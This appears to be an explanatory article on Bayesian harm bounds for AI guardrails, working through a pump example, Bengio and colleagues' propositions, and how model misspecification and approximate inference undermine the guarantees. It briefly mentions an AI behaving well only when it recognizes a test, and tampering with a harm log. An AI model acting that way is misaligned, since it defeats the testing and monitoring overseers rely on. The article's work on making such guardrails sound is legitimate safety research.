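# Model misspecification and approximate inference in Bayesian safety guarantees for AI

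## Priors, posteriors and safety guarantees

A Bayesian safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical upper limit on the probability that an action by the system causes harm. The limit comes from Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertain beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as data arrive. Computer scientists have proposed such guarantees for AI systems capable enough that one bad action could be catastrophic. The proofs assume that the correct account of the world is among those under consideration and that a computer carries out the revision exactly. Model misspecification is a failure of the first assumption, and approximate inference is any method used in place of the exact revision. Large statistical models usually involve both, so the value of a guarantee depends on how much of it still holds under these conditions.

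### An update with three hypotheses

Suppose an AI system controls an industrial pump. The pump has only run at low speed, and the system is considering running it at full speed, which might burst it. A vibration sensor trips on some runs but not others. The pump may be sound, have a worn bearing, or have a cracked shaft. Each of these possibilities becomes a *hypothesis* once we specify its probabilities. A hypothesis (called a "theory" in some papers) is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, and it also gives each action a probability of harm. The hypotheses with nonzero weight make up the *hypothesis class*.

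Before looking at data, the engineers give each hypothesis a weight, its *prior* probability. They then watch five low-speed runs, and the sensor trips on the first and the fourth. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to exactly these observations. A pump with a worn bearing trips the sensor on 30% of runs, so its likelihood is 0.3² × 0.7³, or about 0.031. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

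P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

In this formula, h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the normalizing constant P(D) is the sum of the products over the whole class. The left-hand side is the *posterior* probability of h.

| Hypothesis | Sensor trips, per run | Pump bursts at full speed | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| Worn bearing | 30% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.031 | 0.53 |
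| Cracked shaft | 60% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.26 |

Averaging the three burst probabilities, weighted by the posterior, gives a single probability that the pump bursts. This *posterior predictive* probability is 0.21 × 0.001 + 0.53 × 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.20, or about 5.8%, up from a little above 4% before the five runs. The cracked shaft accounts for nine tenths of the new figure, although that hypothesis has only about a quarter of the posterior weight.

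Engineers can supply priors for a pump, but an AI system that reasons about the world at large needs a more general method. Yoshua Bengio's February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed writing hypotheses as computer programs and giving a program of L bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Shorter programs get higher priors, and every program gets a prior above zero, but it can be tiny. A 100-bit hypothesis gets a factor of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the strength of the eventual guarantee depends on that number.

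### KL divergence

How fast data separate two hypotheses depends on how different their predictions are. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. It is the expected value of the log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, where the first distribution supplies the data. For two coins that land heads with probability p and r, it is

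KL(p ‖ r) = p ln(p / r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

If a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223. The divergence is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when observations are independent draws from the true process, the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior weight on the truth to the weight on a rival grows, on average, by the KL divergence per observation. Over twenty tosses of the fair coin, the expected growth is about 4.46, which is the logarithm of 87. Someone who began with even odds between the two coins would typically end with odds of around 87 to 1 for the fair one, though the figure varies a good deal with the outcomes of the tosses.

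KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the 80% coin as the truth and the fair coin as the rival, the divergence is 0.193, compared with 0.223 when the roles are reversed. The difference is small here, but it can be infinite. If the truth is a fair coin and the rival gives tails zero probability, the divergence is infinite, because a single tail rules out the rival. With the roles swapped, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69, because a long run of heads is improbable for a fair coin but not impossible. An approximation method that minimizes KL divergence in one direction can therefore make quite different mistakes from one that minimizes it in the other.

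### What a guarantee claims

Developers now judge the safety of an AI system mostly by testing it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests spot checks and says he thinks the law should require them. He points out that a failed test reveals a problem, but passing every test doesn't show that the system is safe, because deployment may differ from the test, attackers may be more inventive than the testers, or the system may have recognized the test and behaved well during it.

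If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But this bound applies to the average over situations drawn in the same way as the tests. It does not limit the risk of a particular unusual action, and it does not apply at all if the system behaves differently when it is being tested.

A Bayesian safety guarantee concerns a particular action. It has the form "with probability at least 99%, the true probability that this action, in this context, causes harm is at most 1%". The 1% is the *harm bound*, an upper bound on the true probability of harm, computed from the posterior. The 99% allows for the chance that the data so far happen to be misleading. A system can compute the bound while it runs and use it in a *guardrail*, a check that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.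 With a threshold of 5%, a guardrail that used the posterior predictive probability would keep the pump at low speed.

This idea belongs to a wider program called guaranteed safe AI, a name taken from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. Their scheme has three components. A world model describes what follows from an action, a safety specification defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy violates the specification according to the world model. For the pump, the weighted hypotheses are the world model, "the pump does not burst" is the specification, and the comparison with 5% is the verifier.

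Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put the scheme in Bayesian form by treating harm as a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the hypothesis. This form can also represent uncertainty about the specification. If people have described harm in ordinary language, different hypotheses can include different interpretations of that description, and the posterior assigns probabilities to these interpretations as well as to whatever else the hypotheses differ on.

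The verifier's proofs are about the world model, so an error in the model can make the guarantee wrong. Most of the later argument is about how large such errors can be. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can also analyze formally. It cites earlier work in which the error of the learned abstraction can be measured, so that a guarantee can allow for it.

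### Why keep more than the best hypothesis

In the pump example, the worn bearing is the most probable hypothesis and has the highest likelihood. The cracked shaft explains the five runs nearly as well (0.023 against 0.031), but a system that kept only the worn bearing hypothesis would put the chance of a burst at 1% and go to full speed.

Bengio's case for the Bayesian approach starts from this kind of mistake. Maximum likelihood training looks for a hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability, and reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns the most reward. Either can settle on one explanation, usually implicit in a neural network's weights, because the objective doesn't require keeping the others. The resulting system is sometimes confidently wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", argues that when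 two explanations fit equally well and one of them predicts harm, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the system should average over both.

More data would distinguish a worn bearing from a cracked shaft, but it does not always help, and Bengio draws on the theory of causation to explain why. Two quantities may rise and fall together because the first causes changes in the second or because the second causes changes in the first. Both explanations can fit passive observations equally well, however much data is collected, but they imply different results when someone intervenes to change the first quantity. An AI system intervenes when it acts, so it can face the questions that its observational data leave open.

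Averaging is still too weak for a guarantee. If the shaft is cracked, the true probability of a burst is 20%, more than three times the average of 5.8%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the situation to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote can go against that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate cannot understate the danger, because it is at least as high as the right member's. Bengio therefore proposes that a cautious AI reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it causes major harm.

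The rule may block harmless actions, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from those actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave open how much this would hamper a system, which would be safe but useless if its guardrail blocked nearly everything.

### The two assumptions

The committee argument's first assumption is that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the true data-generating process is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight. A class that does not contain the true process is *misspecified*, and the argument fails for it.

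The most recent work still relies on the assumption. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) list it among their formal requirements. They defend it by pointing to the breadth of their hypothesis language, which includes ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any effective calculation, the class would then include every known scientific model.

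This is a good reason to expect the class to be rich, but a weaker reason to expect it to be realizable. Their definition requires a correct model to reproduce the true probability distribution over everything under consideration, including the process that selected the data. Known scientific models are accurate within a domain and fail outside it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest future work on bounds that need only partial explanations, partly to avoid assuming that one hypothesis gets everything right.

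The theorems' second assumption is that the system has the exact posterior, P(h | D). A real system would instead compute an *approximate posterior* q, because the normalizing constant of the exact posterior is hard to compute. For the pump, this constant is a sum of three numbers. In general, it is a sum over every combination of the unknowns that the hypotheses leave unspecified. For example, finding the probability of rain given that the grass is wet requires considering every combination of snow, sprinklers and anything else that wets grass. With 300 yes-or-no unknowns, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues name the effect of the approximation error on their bound as an open problem.

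Neither assumption is unique to AI safety. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019) argue in *Generalized Variational Inference* that standard Bayesian inference relies on a well-specified prior, a well-specified likelihood and unlimited computing power. They consider these three assumptions harmless in many applications but often false in large-scale machine learning, where an AI guardrail would have to work.

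### Three gaps

Error can enter in three places between the world and the number that a guardrail compares with its threshold. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes them for trained predictors in physics, and the distinction also applies to posteriors.

Misspecification is the gap between the truth and the hypothesis class. Suppose the pump's real fault is a loose coupling, which trips the sensor on 35% of runs and bursts the pump on half of all full-speed attempts. However long the engineers watch, no posterior over the three hypotheses in the table can give a harm estimate above 20%, because that is the highest estimate under any of the three. Even the most pessimistic hypothesis therefore underestimates the true risk of 50%. Only a larger or better hypothesis class can close this gap.

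The ordinary gap is the one between finite and unlimited data. Five runs leave real doubt about whether the fault is a worn bearing or a cracked shaft, and a few hundred more would nearly remove that doubt. A poorly chosen prior also contributes to this gap, but enough informative data will overcome its effect if the prior gives the truth some probability.

The gap between the exact and the computed posterior comes from limited computation. Suppose an approximation method assigns no probability to the cracked-shaft hypothesis and divides that probability between the other two. The estimated chance of a burst falls from 5.8% to 0.7%, and the guardrail allows the action, even though the class contained the right hypothesis and the data supported it. The remedy is more or better computation, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the term "computational uncertainty" to distinguish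 this from the uncertainty that more observations would reduce.

Haußmann and colleagues add a fourth source of error, a change in conditions between training and use. A complete hypothesis would also describe how conditions change, so in the Bayesian setting a change that no hypothesis describes is a case of misspecification. They also warn that the sources interact in practice. For example, misspecification can alter how a method behaves on small samples as well as in the limit.

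When data are scarce, the posterior spreads its weight over several hypotheses, and a cautious guardrail responds by blocking more. Misspecification and approximate inference leave no such sign in the posterior, which matters for a safety guarantee. A posterior over a misspecified class can concentrate almost entirely on one wrong hypothesis, and an approximate posterior that has lost a hypothesis looks just like an exact posterior that has ruled it out.

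## How a harm bound is derived from an exact posterior

A system that computes a harm bound does not know which hypothesis is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues show that the true hypothesis, whichever it is, is unlikely to have a very small posterior weight. A system that checks every hypothesis above some very small weight will therefore probably check the true one. They give one version of the argument for independent observations and another for observations that may depend on everything before them.

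### Independent observations

Suppose the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, and no two hypotheses describe the same distribution. Then, with probability one, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1 as data accumulate. From some point on, the true hypothesis therefore has more posterior weight than any other in the class. This result, known as *posterior consistency*, is Proposition 3.1 of the paper.

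The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. In Doob's setting, the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, and the posterior concentrates on it with probability one. As Miller explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018), the theorem allows exceptions, but their total prior probability must be zero, so no hypothesis with positive prior probability can be an exception.

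Proposition 3.3 uses consistency to derive a harm bound. For a proposed action, it selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and uses the probability of harm under that hypothesis as the bound. Once the true hypothesis has the largest posterior weight, this bound is at least as high as the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. If the selected hypothesis is not the true one, it has a smaller weight but at least as large a product, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

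For the pump after five runs, the products are 0.0002 for the sound pump, 0.005 for the worn bearing and 0.053 for the cracked shaft. The cautious choice is the cracked shaft, and the harm bound is 20%.

The result guarantees the bound only once the truth has taken the lead. This happens after some finite number of observations, but the theorem does not give the number, and the posterior does not show whether the system has reached it. Suppose the shaft is cracked. The next five runs then have about a 1% chance of all being quiet. If they are, the posterior weights become 57% for the sound pump, 41% for the worn bearing and 1.3% for the cracked shaft. The worn bearing now has the largest product, so the harm bound falls to 1% while the true risk is still 20%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the truth has not yet taken the lead.

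The KL divergence gives the average rate at which evidence accumulates for the true hypothesis over one rival. A usable bound on the time to convergence would have to cover every rival at once, and it would depend on which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues do not derive such a bound, though they note that convergence rates would follow if the variances of the log-likelihood ratios had a common upper limit.

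### Observations that depend on the past

An AI system that acts doesn't receive independent observations, because its actions affect what it sees next and its behavior changes as it learns. The second version of the argument therefore allows the probability of each new observation under a hypothesis to depend on the whole history.

Under these conditions, the true hypothesis may never become the most probable one. For example, two hypotheses can disagree about the first observation and agree about all later ones, so no further data will distinguish them. The proof therefore establishes a weaker result, that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis is unlikely to fall below a certain bound.

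It uses the inverse of that weight, W = 1 / P(truth | D), which is large when the posterior gives the truth little weight. Suppose again that the shaft is cracked. Its prior weight is 0.2, so W starts at 5. The probability that the sensor trips on the first run, averaged over the three hypotheses, is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.26. If the sensor trips, the weight of the cracked shaft rises to 0.12 / 0.26, or 0.46, and W falls to 2.17. If it does not trip, the weight falls to 0.08 / 0.74, or 0.11, and W rises to 9.25. A cracked shaft trips the sensor on 60% of runs, so the expected value of W after the run is 0.6 × 2.17 + 0.4 × 9.25 = 5, the same as its starting value.

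This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let R(z) be the real probability that the next observation is z, and let M(z) be the posterior predictive probability of z. Write W′ for the value of W after the observation. Summing over the observations that can really occur,

(1) E[W′] = Σ R(z) × 1 / P(truth | D, z)

(2) E[W′] = W × Σ R(z) × M(z) / P(z | truth, D)

(3) E[W′] = W × Σ M(z)

(4) E[W′] ≤ W

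Line 2 relies on the posterior being exact. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the truth by P(z | truth, D) / M(z), so it multiplies W by the inverse of that factor. In an approximate posterior, the weight of the truth would change by some other factor.

Line 3 uses realizability, the assumption that the class contains the process that produces the data. The real probability R(z) cancels against P(z | truth, D) only because this assumption makes them equal. Without it, the expected value of W can rise. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind and identifies the same cancellation as the step that uses realizability.

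Line 4 again uses the exactness of the posterior. The posterior weights sum to one, and so do the predictions of each hypothesis, so M(z) sums to one over all conceivable observations. The sum in line 4 can be less than one because some hypotheses may give probability to observations that never actually occur.

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that never rises on average. Someone who buys a share at 5 and plans to sell it at 100 cannot expect a profit, so the chance that the price ever reaches 100 is at most 5 in 100. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, in general, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L.

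To get the floor, choose a tolerated failure probability δ and set L to 1 / (δ × P(truth)). The starting value of W is 1 / P(truth), so the ratio of the two is δ. This gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time,

P(truth | D) ≥ δ × P(truth)

If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then with 95% probability its posterior weight never falls below 0.0005, one twentieth of its prior weight, however long the system runs.

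The bound must hold at every time because a guardrail consults the posterior before each action. A standard confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, warn that recomputing such intervals as data arrive can quickly lead to overconfident and wrong results. Ville's inequality avoids this problem because it bounds the probability that W ever exceeds a given threshold.

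*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a 2022 review, calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice. Bengio and colleagues construct a case that nearly reaches the floor. The true hypothesis gives the first observation a 5% chance of being a 1, while its only rival makes a 1 certain. Under both, all later observations are tosses of a fair coin. If the truth has prior weight 0.01 and the first observation is a 1, its weight drops to 0.000505, and no later observation can raise it.

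### The plausible set

The floor directly gives a weak harm bound, Proposition 4.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior weight and its harm probability, divided by δ × P(truth). For the pump after five runs, with the cracked shaft as the truth, the bound is 0.053 / 0.01, or about 530%, which excludes nothing because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

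Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 improve on this by using the floor to choose which hypotheses to consider. They rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and include one in the *plausible set* if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all higher-ranked hypotheses. That total is never more than one, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ × P(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ the floor keeps the true hypothesis in the set at all times. The highest harm probability given by any hypothesis in the set is then at least as high as the true harm probability.

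In the example with a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must therefore be below 0.0005. For the pump, the cracked shaft has a prior weight of 0.2, so α must be below 0.01. The table shows the result of applying two values of α to the posterior after the unlucky sequence of ten runs.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Share of running total | In the set at α = 0.009 | In the set at α = 0.02 | Pump bursts |
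|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.573 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.1% |
| Worn bearing | 0.414 | 0.42 | yes | yes | 1% |
| Cracked shaft | 0.013 | 0.013 | yes | no | 20% |

With α = 0.009, the harm bound stays at 20%, whereas it fell to 1% under the method for independent data. With α = 0.02, it would be 1% under this method too. One more quiet run would lower the posterior probability of a cracked shaft to 0.6%, below the 0.9% floor. Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever falling below that floor to 5%.

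The bound holds for every action at once. It can fail only if the true hypothesis drops out of the set, and that does not depend on which action the agent is considering. The agent can therefore compare thousands of candidate actions without raising the 5% chance of failure.

The set is also finite, with at most 1/α members. Every hypothesis ranked above the nth weighs at least as much as it does, so the nth cannhave more than 1/n of the running total. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduced this set and proved the floor for it, uses the same count. At α = 0.0004, for example, the set has at most 2,500 hypotheses. But the system has to find them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

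Consulting several hypotheses also helps when the data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose a system learns about harm from a log. Under one hypothesis, harm means that something bad happened, and under another, that the log recorded something bad. As long as the log works, both make the same predictions about the data, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. A system that kept only the hypothesis with more weight might treat tampering with the log as harmless. With a small enough α, both hypotheses very probably stay in the set while the log works. If tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

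### Choosing α without knowing the truth

The condition on α depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and the engineers don't know which hypothesis is true. With three hypotheses, they can use the smallest of the three prior weights. In an infinite class, the weights have no positive minimum, so every choice of α leaves some hypotheses uncovered. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's prior weight. The engineers have to estimate that weight, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on how to do it.

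Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a different set that avoids the estimate. They keep each hypothesis whose posterior weight is more than δ times its prior weight. The same supermartingale argument shows that this set contains the truth at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, so the highest harm probability under any hypothesis in it would also be a valid harm bound. But the set has no size limit. A hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a trillion stays in until the data reduce its weight by a factor of 1/δ, and for any given action, a large class is likely to contain such a hypothesis that predicts disaster.

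These arguments also explain why Bengio and colleagues require a countable class, one whose members could be written in a numbered list. Prior weights must add up to one, so only countably many hypotheses can have positive weight. If the pump's trip rate could be any real number between 0 and 1 and the prior were spread smoothly over them, each exact rate would have a prior weight of zero. W would start at infinity and the floor would be zero. Doob's theorem would not help either, because any single rate could be one of its exceptions.

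Restricting the hypotheses to a countable set still leaves room for every computer program, since each program is a finite string of symbols. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider the assumption "innocuous" because the class of world models that programs can approximate is so broad. But a class that broad has to give some hypotheses very small prior weights. A hypothesis with a prior weight of 8 × 10⁻³¹ would need an α below 4 × 10⁻³² for 95% confidence.

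Two approaches might extend the harm bound to continuous classes. The construction by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also works with probability densities, because it compares each hypothesis only with its own prior. For smooth families with a fixed number of parameters, other theorems show that the posterior concentrates in a small region around the truth. Either approach would still need a way to turn its result into a bound on harm.

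### Caution and usefulness

A smaller α makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful. Lowering α can only add hypotheses to the plausible set, and each addition can raise the harm bound but never lower it. The loss of usefulness shrinks over time with independent data, because wrong hypotheses lose posterior weight and drop out of the set. With dependent data, a wrong hypothesis that predicts harm can stay in the set forever if it agrees with the truth about everything observed.

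The guardrail may also prevent the observations that would show it is too cautious. If it blocks full speed because the shaft might be cracked, the engineers never see how the pump behaves at full speed. Cohen and Hutter addressed this problem in an earlier design, a reinforcement learner that plans for the worst case among the most likely world models. Their agent can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a possible remedy for their own guardrail's overcaution.

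Cohen, Hutter and Nanda measured how much help such a system needs. Their system imitates a human demonstrator using a set of plausible models of that person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the system asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. In a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients, the system had 531,441 models to choose from and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which brought a client request, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

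That is far better than the theory guarantees. The theorem bounds the sum of the cubed probability of asking over all time steps, and the bound grows with the inverse cube of α. For these settings the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the system asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. The simulation shows that a very cautious system can be useful when its models make sharply different predictions and the demonstrator's answers quickly eliminate most of the models. A class with many near-copies of the true model would take longer to narrow down.

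### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns about their rewards by trying them. Each of the ten arms has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each payout adds random noise to that average. The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the expected average reward of the best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety.

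Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists is a hypothesis with the same prior weight. The agent prefers arms with higher expected rewards and updates its posterior after each payout. Its choices change as it learns, so the data are not independent. An episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each rejects an arm when its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold C:

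- The posterior predictive guardrail averages over all hypotheses.
- The cautious-maximizer guardrail follows Proposition 3.3, although the data violate its assumption of independence.
- The plausible-set guardrail follows Proposition 4.5.
- The "cheating" guardrail uses the true hypothesis, as a standard of comparison.

With α near zero, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. The cautious maximizer was about as conservative. With α near one, the plausible-set guardrail rarely intervened and deaths were frequent. Riskier settings increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the highest values of α reduced it because so many episodes ended early. At intermediate values, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the experiment shows that α controls the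 trade-off between deaths and reward, but not that the plausible set achieves a better one than simple averaging.

Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at C = 0.1. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A harm bound applies to one action, so a system that acts many times needs a much lower threshold than the overall risk its developers would accept.

Bengio and colleagues checked how often the harm bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm in a further 10,000 episodes, with arms chosen at random and no rejections or deaths. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. At these larger values, the bound still held much more often than the theory required.

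At large α, the estimate was usually too low for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, where underestimating matters most. The average was still good because of the less dangerous arms, whose risk is easier to overestimate. A developer who checked only how often the bound held across all actions could therefore choose an α that fails on the dangerous ones.

Both assumptions hold throughout the experiment because the simulator draws the hidden list from the same 1,024 possibilities that make up the hypothesis class, and a computer can update 1,024 weights exactly. Bengio describes these as toy settings chosen to allow exact calculation. The deaths at large α therefore come from consulting too few hypotheses and tolerating too much risk. The experiment does not test how the guardrails would perform if the true list were missing from the class or the weights were only approximate.

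## What the posterior does when every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose again that the pump's real fault is the loose coupling that the engineers left out, with a trip rate of 35% and a 50% chance of a burst at full speed. Bayes' rule still gives the three wrong hypotheses weights that add up to one. As runs accumulate, almost all the weight moves to the worn bearing, because its trip rate of 30% is closest to 35%. The worn bearing also implies a 1% chance of a burst, so the harm bound ends up at 1% when the true risk is 50%.

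### The closest hypothesis

When two hypotheses are both wrong, each observation changes the log ratio of their weights, on average, by the difference between their KL divergences from the true process. The hypothesis with the smaller divergence therefore gains weight relative to the other. The *closest hypothesis* in a misspecified class is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true process.

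| Hypothesis | Sensor trips, per run | KL divergence from the loose coupling | Pump bursts at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 0.227 | 0.1% |
| Worn bearing | 30% | 0.006 | 1% |
| Cracked shaft | 60% | 0.127 | 20% |

The worn bearing gains about 0.121 on the cracked shaft with each run. With the original priors and α = 0.009, the cracked shaft drops out of the plausible set after about 36 runs on average, and the harm bound falls from 20% to 1%. Further runs only make the system more certain of the worn bearing.

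*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) contains the first general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior and the true process. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong it may contain several values, and the posterior may never settle among them.

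In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) covered much richer hypothesis classes, such as all mixtures of bell curves with centers in a fixed interval. They proved that the posterior concentrates near the closest hypothesis if the prior puts enough weight near it and the class is not too complex. Without such conditions, the posterior may not concentrate there.

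Bengio and colleagues point out that their consistency result for independent data carries over to this situation, except that the posterior converges to the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence instead of to the truth. The harm bound then becomes an upper limit on the probability of harm under the closest hypothesis, which for the pump is 1%.

The closest hypothesis can still be good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve through noisy data and wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the right curve, because the error is in a part of the model that doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, a harm bound would still hold if the closest hypothesis happened to be right about harm, but the convergence theorems give no reason to expect this.

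It is also unclear what a posterior weight means when no hypothesis is true. One answer, reviewed by Jewson (2026) in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, is that the posterior is the distribution that best balances fitting the data and staying near the prior, whether or not the model is correct. This may justify using the posterior, but it doesn't make the weights probabilities that a hypothesis is true, and the harm bound requires a true hypothesis. Jewson adds that in models with a fixed number of parameters, a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong model.

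### Credible sets and coverage

For a continuous parameter, statisticians often report a *credible set*, a region that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a reason to trust such sets. If the model is correct and smooth and the sample is large, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, and its 95% credible set contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. Statisticians call this percentage the set's *coverage*.

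Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for wrong models. The posterior is still approximately normal, and its center approaches the closest parameter value, but its width is generally wrong. For a single parameter and n observations, the two relevant variances are

posterior variance = 1 / (nV)

variance of the estimate over repeated samples = J / (nV²)

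Here V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at the same point, which measures how much that slope differs from one observation to the next. When the model is correct, J equals V and the two formulas agree. With several parameters, the second formula becomes the matrix product V⁻¹JV⁻¹, known as the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

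In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a statistician estimates the mean of observations that she assumes are normal with variance 1, but the true variance is σ². Then V is 1 and J is σ². The 95% credible set extends 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If the observations are normal with variance 4, the set contains the true mean in only 67% of samples. With variance 100, the figure is 16%, and with variance 0.25 it is 99.99%. The sample size cancels out, so more data make the set narrower without changing its coverage.

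Later work suggests that this mismatch is typical. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes that we should not in general expect valid coverage from the usual posterior of a wrong model. According to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), the posterior variances can be larger than the sampling variances, equal to them or smaller, so a safety engineer can't correct for the problem by always assuming that the intervals are too narrow. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves the normal limit for wrong models without the usual smoothness conditions, provided that the log-likelihood is concave in the parameter and the prior is log-concave.

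Correcting the posterior's width would still not give a valid harm bound. Suppose the observations are pressure readings and the pump bursts if the pressure rises more than 3 units above its mean. The closest hypothesis has exactly the right mean but assumes a variance of 1, so the chance of a burst under it is 0.13%. If the true variance is 4, the chance is 6.7%, about fifty times as high. A perfectly calibrated interval for the mean would not reveal this error, because the error is in the variance, which the model treats as known.

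### Two wrong coins

The harm bound for dependent data relies on the supermartingale argument, which breaks down in the following example. A coin is fair, but the class contains only two hypotheses, one with a 60% chance of heads and the other with a 40% chance. They have equal prior weights and the same KL divergence from the truth, about 0.020.

The 60% hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.5, so its inverse weight W is 2. If the first flip is heads, the weight rises to 0.6 and W falls to 1.67. If it is tails, the weight falls to 0.4 and W rises to 2.5. If the hypothesis were true, the expected value of W after the flip would be 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2, the same as before. But the coin is fair, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 2.08.

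The proof fails at line 3, which cancels the real probability of an observation against its probability under the true hypothesis. Here the two probabilities differ, and W rises on average. By symmetry, the same is true for the 40% hypothesis. The increases compound, and after 100 flips the expected value of W is about 3,000 for either hypothesis. Ville's inequality applies only to a quantity that doesn't rise on average, so it no longer guarantees a lower bound on any hypothesis's weight.

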